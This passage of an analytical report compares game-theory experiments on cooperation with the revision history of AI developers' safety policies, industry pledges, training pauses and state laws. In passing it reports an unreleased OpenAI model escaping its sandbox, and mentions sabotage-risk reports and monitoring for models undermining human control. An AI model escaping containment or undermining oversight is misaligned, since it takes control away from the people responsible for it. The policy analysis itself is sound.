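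Even so, an estimated 23 percent of players in that 8-point group always violated. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more. Similarly, a government that expects the worst of its enemy could keep violating because its own violations prevent it from seeing how the enemy would respond to restraint.

Some players reported trying to exploit leniency by cooperating at first and then violating, hoping their partner would blame the computer. The researchers estimated that very few played this way throughout. They also found that a player could have earned slightly more by violating in the first round and then playing leniently, but hardly anyone did.

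These players knew exactly how often accidents happened, whereas Britain, after the sinking of the Athenia, had to guess how often German commanders disobeyed orders. A player who guessed wrong also lost only a few points, and no lives were at risk.

### Seeing and stating intentions

If cooperation falls because players doubt each other's intentions, removing that doubt should restore it. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by showing players both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out, which could differ because of errors. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and more than two-thirds of players responded only to intentions.

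When cooperation was worth little, about 15 percent of participants still punished a partner's accidental violation as if it were deliberate. When it was worth more, about 19 percent were unusually tolerant and retaliated only if a partner had meant to violate and succeeded. An accident is therefore more dangerous to a restraint that the parties barely value, even when everyone knows it was an accident.

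Governments and companies can state their intentions but rarely prove them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players in a game with errors send messages about their intentions. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Messages increased cooperation when it was worth a lot and reduced it when it was worth little. Arechar and colleagues conclude that talk helps only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. Spencer and Russell (2025), in *When words fail*, report more cooperation among players who could not communicate.

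These results suggest that a German apology for the Athenia would have had the best chance of working while both sides still valued the submarine rules. But the players were individuals who made their own decisions, while the German government would also have had to convince Britain that it controlled its navy.

### Officials and AI models as players

Role-playing games reintroduce organizations and negotiation. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the future of AI, has four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort, and a facilitator works out the results. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes the game on its *Intelligence Rising* page as a workshop for present and future decision-makers.

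*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Players could attempt the kind of bargain that the two-player race ruled out. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements, and events in the game then tested how robust those agreements were. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a race.

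However, these lessons come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, not a controlled comparison. Three of the paper's four authors helped develop the game, which was designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its rules and its facilitators' rulings may therefore steer players toward the dangers its designers already expected. The games are better for finding ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how often agreements would fail.

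Pham and colleagues had AI models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for the human participants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of a single model.

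The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. Its moves matched its rival's largely because both faced the same level of danger, which made it seem to respond strongly to its rival. Shared danger could also make two human rivals look as if they were retaliating.

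In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, while a sister model chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time. These rates do not show the steady rise with more rivals that Gan's model predicts. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding rivals.

A model's choices may not reflect an understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Instructions also had a large effect. The models tested with assigned roles chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told to play a company executive with the greatest appetite for risk than when told to play one with the least. In people, appetite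 for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play.

Other researchers have used AI models to play governments. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which models differed systematically in how they handled the same kind of confrontation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. The games were long enough to show immediate reciprocity but too short to show whether trust would build or break down, and they had no human players for comparison.

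## What AI developers' own safety policies show

Unlike the players in these experiments, who had made no promises to each other, AI companies have published dated safety commitments. Readers can compare each version with the last, much as historians compare successive orders to submarine commanders. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Its version log (Anthropic, 2026) includes marked-up comparisons for most of the minor revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, which changed the most.

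### The promise to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

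Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements in time. It would test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. If a test triggered before the protections were ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

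A separate statement, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, calls the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and says the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic was a little more cautious when it announced the policy, writing that the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause if safety work fell behind.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic gave rivals' behavior almost no weight. It would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom." The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which case Anthropic could loosen its rules, but only after consulting governments. This was a narrow exception for necessity,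 like the clause in the cruiser rules that let a captor sink a prize it could not bring to port.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, after a year of trying to comply with its policy. In its log, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that rushing made the tests worse and that the science could not yet support a precise number. These changes look like corrections to a badly drawn rule, but Anthropic was also making the rule easier to keep after missing a deadline under it.

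The same revision gave rivals' behavior much more weight. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace the change in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their comparison of the versions for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The clause was still there in May 2025, when Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger in such a case. If it used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

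Under this wording, Anthropic could relax its safeguards on the basis of a forecast, before any rival had done anything wrong. Britain's 1938 handbook for merchant captains was stricter, because captains could fire first only after the enemy had changed its policy.

Anthropic made two changes in 2025 without citing rivals. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger.

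Both arguments are reasonable, but level 3 protections took effect for the first time that same month. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, which made compliance easier. It may have realized what the rule required only as the deadline approached, or it may have narrowed the rule to match the protections it had ready.

### The rewrite of February 2026

In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still firmly promised to pause training if the model became capable enough to need level 3 security and the company did not have it. In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low.

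Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. The US political climate had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements planned for later levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

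Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would "set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic therefore rewrote its policy in response to what rivals might do, and argued that the change was necessary because of what would be lost in a pause. This argument has less support than Holtzendorff's claim of necessity in 1916, which came with figures that his opponents could check. Anthropic's announcement and policy contain no estimate of how far a pause would set the company back or how much safety research would be lost. The company also wrote that it had put the level 3 protections in place alone and "at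 reasonable costs", so its argument concerns requirements that it had not yet faced. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that in an interview with Time, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cited competitive pressure and the need for flexibility.

One of those requirements was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress in the field. It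 also changed the requirement to write the detailed explanation into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The old policy did not require this report, so Anthropic was doing much of the work while removing the obligation. It also said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But one would expect the same timing from a company that drops a restraint when it is about to become burdensome.

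Good evidence also supports the competing explanation, that the rule was badly designed. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. A rule that punishes honest reporting will tend to produce bad reports whatever competitors do. This argument supports changing how the thresholds worked, but it does not by itself explain why the replacement had to make delay depend on rivals.

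### What the new policy requires

Version 3.0 added duties as well as removing them. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of its governance. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, nonbinding goals and grade its own progress. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any existing protection, and it promised unconditionally to keep its level 3 safeguards.

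The promises to delay depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals at this level have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
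| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row is inferred from what the other three rows leave out and does not appear in the policy. A race would be most dangerous in this case. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts precautions because it sees a rival close behind.

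The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic would hold back unless it found that a rival was reckless. It now promises to hold back only if it finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. If two companies adopted this policy and each waited for strong evidence about the other, neither would have to go first, even if both wanted to slow down. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model when the danger is in the middle range.

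Later versions of the policy were stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April 2026 Anthropic stated more clearly that it could still pause when the policy did not require it, and it gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it had cut material from a public Risk Report. But it also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the uncut version, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This reduction matters because employees who can read the full report are one of the few checks on what a company tells the public.

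The July version also refined the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons probably connected to automation. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two successive ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total. Anthropic said it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

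That made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic declared it met four months later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because either expected progress or a particular model can meet the threshold. But the duty to seek outside review applies to individual models that cross the threshold, so the 10 November determination does not trigger it.

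The current policy did not require a halt at that point, but Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models at the end of the month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### OpenAI's clause and the other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels, which determine whether the company can release a model or develop it further. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully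 increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic adopted a similar clause in October 2024, six months before OpenAI, though The AI Downside presents OpenAI's clause as a step that one company took. Anthropic's clause was also easier to use because it covered rivals that were only about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted. OpenAI must also confirm the facts, which gives some protection against misjudging a rival. Outsiders can see that a company has released a model, but they may know little about how it monitors users or guards the model against theft, so a careful company could look careless. Britain faced a similar problem in judging the sinking of the Athenia.

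The condition that a company keep its safeguards above its rival's is weaker than it sounds, because the least careful company can in effect set the minimum for everyone. Suppose three companies have high-risk models, two of them have this clause, and the third releases its model with almost no safeguards. Each of the other two could then reduce its own safeguards to just above the third's if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That judgment becomes easier to make as the world becomes more dangerous.

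OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so using it should leave a public record. In September 2026, The AI Downside criticized OpenAI for having the clause but did not claim that OpenAI had used it.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. Under the framework, the company tests its models for "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for signs that a model is working to undermine human control. In the 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This too allows the company to relax its safeguards if other companies have never promised similar ones, even if no rival has broken a promise.

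Meta's framework of February 2025 instead made comparison with competitors' models part of its definition of danger. A model reaches the most serious level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own no longer qualifies. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out this argument. Elon Musk's company xAI also published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. This was a lapse in compliance, but nothing connects it to rivals' actions.

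The table classifies the main changes by the reasons the companies gave and by the timing.

| Date | Change | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and drops its fixed safety margin | Learning that the rule was badly drawn |
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold or is about to | Preparing for an expected act |
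| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend on wider adoption | Preparing for an expected act |
| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Learning, by its own account |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's release | Preparing for a rival's act |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Learning, though the timing suggests the burden of compliance |
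| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Expected act and necessity claim, with some learning |
| July 2026 | Anthropic shows fewer employees its full Risk Reports | Secrecy and company growth |

No company in these cases said it was responding to something a rival had already done. This is quite different from the autumn of 1939, when German officers could cite British measures. Companies have weakened their policies mainly in anticipation of what rivals might do, as in Morrow's battlefield model.

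Three companies adopted clauses about their rivals within about six months. They may have copied one another, or each may have noticed the same weakness in a promise that only one side had made. The order of publication does not show which. Competitive pressure may also influence companies in ways they do not write down, since they have reasons to present a retreat as a lesson learned.

### Studies of compliance

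The changes above are to the promises themselves. Outside researchers have less evidence about whether companies keep their promises. In July 2026 a public radio report, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), described a third-party review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The loss of Anthropic's pause promise fits that finding, except that Anthropic announced the change and defended it at length.

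The most detailed scoring covers the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, on matters such as testing, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

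Those 11 zeros show that outsiders could not check this commitment for most of the companies that had made it. The 11 companies may still have protected their models, and their silence is partly prudent, because describing security in detail may help attackers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow or missing information about rivals makes cheating worthwhile.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would still have scored only about 50 percent. The scores measure the quality of the written promises, so a company that fully kept to a weak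 framework could still score low.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, graded AI companies in its 2025 AI Safety Index. The AI Downside reports that no company got above a C+, and none got above a D for its plans to control human-level AI.

The three studies don't measure change over time, so a low score may mean that competition has weakened a commitment, or that the commitment was vague or poorly kept from the start. To detect erosion, researchers would have to apply the same rubric to the same companies over several years.

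### The argument for a race to the top

Anthropic's defense is that a company at the front of the field can raise its competitors' safety standards. If it publishes a demanding policy and shows that safeguards are practical, other companies will find it embarrassing or commercially unwise to do less, and governments will have a working model to write into law. On this view, a policy should be judged by its effect on the whole industry, and a company that stopped and fell behind would lose that influence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy also has an internal purpose, to pressure developers to work urgently on reducing risks because they cannot proceed until they have.

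Anthropic's example probably sped up the spread of safety frameworks, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks, that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks by March 2026. But governments were also asking for frameworks, and The AI Downside attributes part of the similarity to safety researchers moving between companies.

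Anthropic's example can also lead competitors to weaken their policies. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will use its rewrite as an excuse to do so without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund nonetheless came to see the rewrite more favorably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, losing its position; kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added; or dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway. Some of Anthropic's critics answer that the company let the promise look more binding than it was. Admitting that a promise will not be kept is better than quietly breaking it, but it also makes the next promise less believable, and a race to the top depends on rivals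 believing such promises.

The best example of a restraint that held is level 3 of Anthropic's safety policy. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter level 3 protections as a precaution. It built filters to check users' requests and the model's answers. It expected the security standard alone to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The company did this without waiting for its rivals, and it has since promised to keep the protections whatever they do.

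Some of Anthropic's newer, nonbinding goals have held too. It had planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, after comparing it with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic has also kept up its reporting, and its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section listing changes to the policy since the previous report.

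These restraints took money and staff time, but none of them required Anthropic to stop training while a competitor continued. Germany's navy was in a similar position when it followed the cruiser rules in September 1939. Accepting restraints that don threaten its competitive position is some evidence of a company's good faith, but little evidence of what it would do if keeping a promise meant falling behind.

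A pause in training would be a harder test, and OpenAI may have carried one out. Voss reports that in August 2026 the company stopped its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". OpenAI's framework limits further development as well as release at that level, so a pause would be the kind of step it calls for. But Voss also reports that business customers lost access to OpenAI's models in the middle of tasks, which stopping a training run would not normally cause. Voss may have combined two separate events or left out a step. Without OpenAI's own account of when training stopped, why, and what had to change before it resumed, the episode is weak evidence that a published limit held under competitive pressure.

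## Joint pledges, pauses and laws among AI developers

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 was one company's decision, as was each safety framework. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, a risk Anthropic cited in February when it dropped its promise to pause. In the autumn, rival developers tried joint pledges, and Anthropic also took some limited steps alone. By then, California had given the frameworks some legal force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

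### The call of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that spending on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarized the three steps the essay proposed. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

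Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed 90 minutes later. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

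Those details included how much to slow down, when to start and how anyone would check. Altman made the most specific promise, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By October Altman was taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that developers would struggle to agree on any joint approach.

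The labs also had a political reason to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that accepting some limits may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher ones. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The US government could have pressured American AI companies into accepting limits, as it had pressured Germany after the attack on the Sussex, but it chose a voluntary agreement.

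### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

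1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

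The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

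The accord left out the main demand of the September call. None of its layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

The later pledge went further than the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that those commitments were nonbinding and covered only future models more powerful than any then available. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. The later pledge added an outside auditor and a board committee in response to the main weakness of the 2023 commitments, which was that outsiders could not check some of the most important promises.

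The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published these dates:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for these safeguards |
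| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline before any outsider had tested its controls. The January standards are internal, so six companies could each meet that deadline with a different set.

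The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by six countries and ten companies on 9 November, is vaguer. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta have joined only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call, so neither pledge covers all the main American competitors. The shared alerts could reduce noise, because a company that learns of an accident directly from the rival responsible is less likely to mistake it for a broken promise.

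### Anthropic slows down alone

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible federal law and disclosed several limits that Anthropic had placed on itself. Two of them concern misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests, and pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data.

| Limit | What Anthropic holds back | When the limit ends |
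|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Pretraining delay | Training of its next model, planned for November | January at the earliest |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days after training |

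The release pause and the pretraining delay have different conditions, although some news reports treated them as a single six-week pause. Anthropic paused releases because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage gives no start date, end date or test that the classifiers must pass. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that it had withdrawn no existing model. The pretraining delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they follow human intentions. Anthropic can extend the delay if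 progress by January is too slow, and it decides for itself when both limits end.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

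The effect on AI progress may be much smaller than the cost to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, modeled both the pretraining delay and the waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. In the model, it delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

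Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

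Still, with rivals close behind, Anthropic accepted a short delay that its published policy did not require. Amodei maintains at least part of the company's February argument against pausing, since he still calls a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and was also in the news for its research on cryptography.

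Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave up anything. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, including the research group METR, are better placed to find out. METR has already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

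Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay, but Anthropic had other reasons to show restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's break with prominent safety researchers and a protest by more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. House Democrats had also named AI regulation as a priority for their new majority, so Anthropic had reason to show that its proposals were workable.

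### What rivals did next

OpenAI responded the same day by repeating the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). But neither company was reported to have matched Anthropic's delay in the following days.

OpenAI may have felt that it had already done its part. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This supports Voss's account of a pause, although Voss attributed it to a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. Because the pause followed a serious incident, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down merely because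 a rival had.

Amodei thinks good practices spread through competition for staff. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

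The embedded evaluators are the best recent example of this kind of imitation. Anthropic committed to them on its own, Altman promised to match the commitment, and all six signatories of the accord then agreed to outside audits, roughly the opposite of tit-for-tat erosion. But evaluators do not stop a company from releasing a product, so rivals could copy the commitment with little competitive disadvantage. Anthropic faces a harder test in January, when it must decide whether to extend a delay that its competitors have not shared.

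### What the state laws enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying with their frameworks.

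However, the company can rewrite the framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for secretly breaking its framework but allows it to weaken the framework openly.

Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy came a month after SB 53 took effect, but it was probably not a test of the law. Anthropic had kept the policy voluntary and published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, so the attorney general probably could not have enforced the policy's promise to pause. Even if the law had covered that promise, Anthropic could have dropped it the same way, by publishing the new text and explaining it.

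A law like SB 53 can also discourage strong promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise limit it commits to but has little to breach if its framework is vague. SB 53 is only partly a common rule, since every large developer has the same duty to keep its promises but each decides what to promise.

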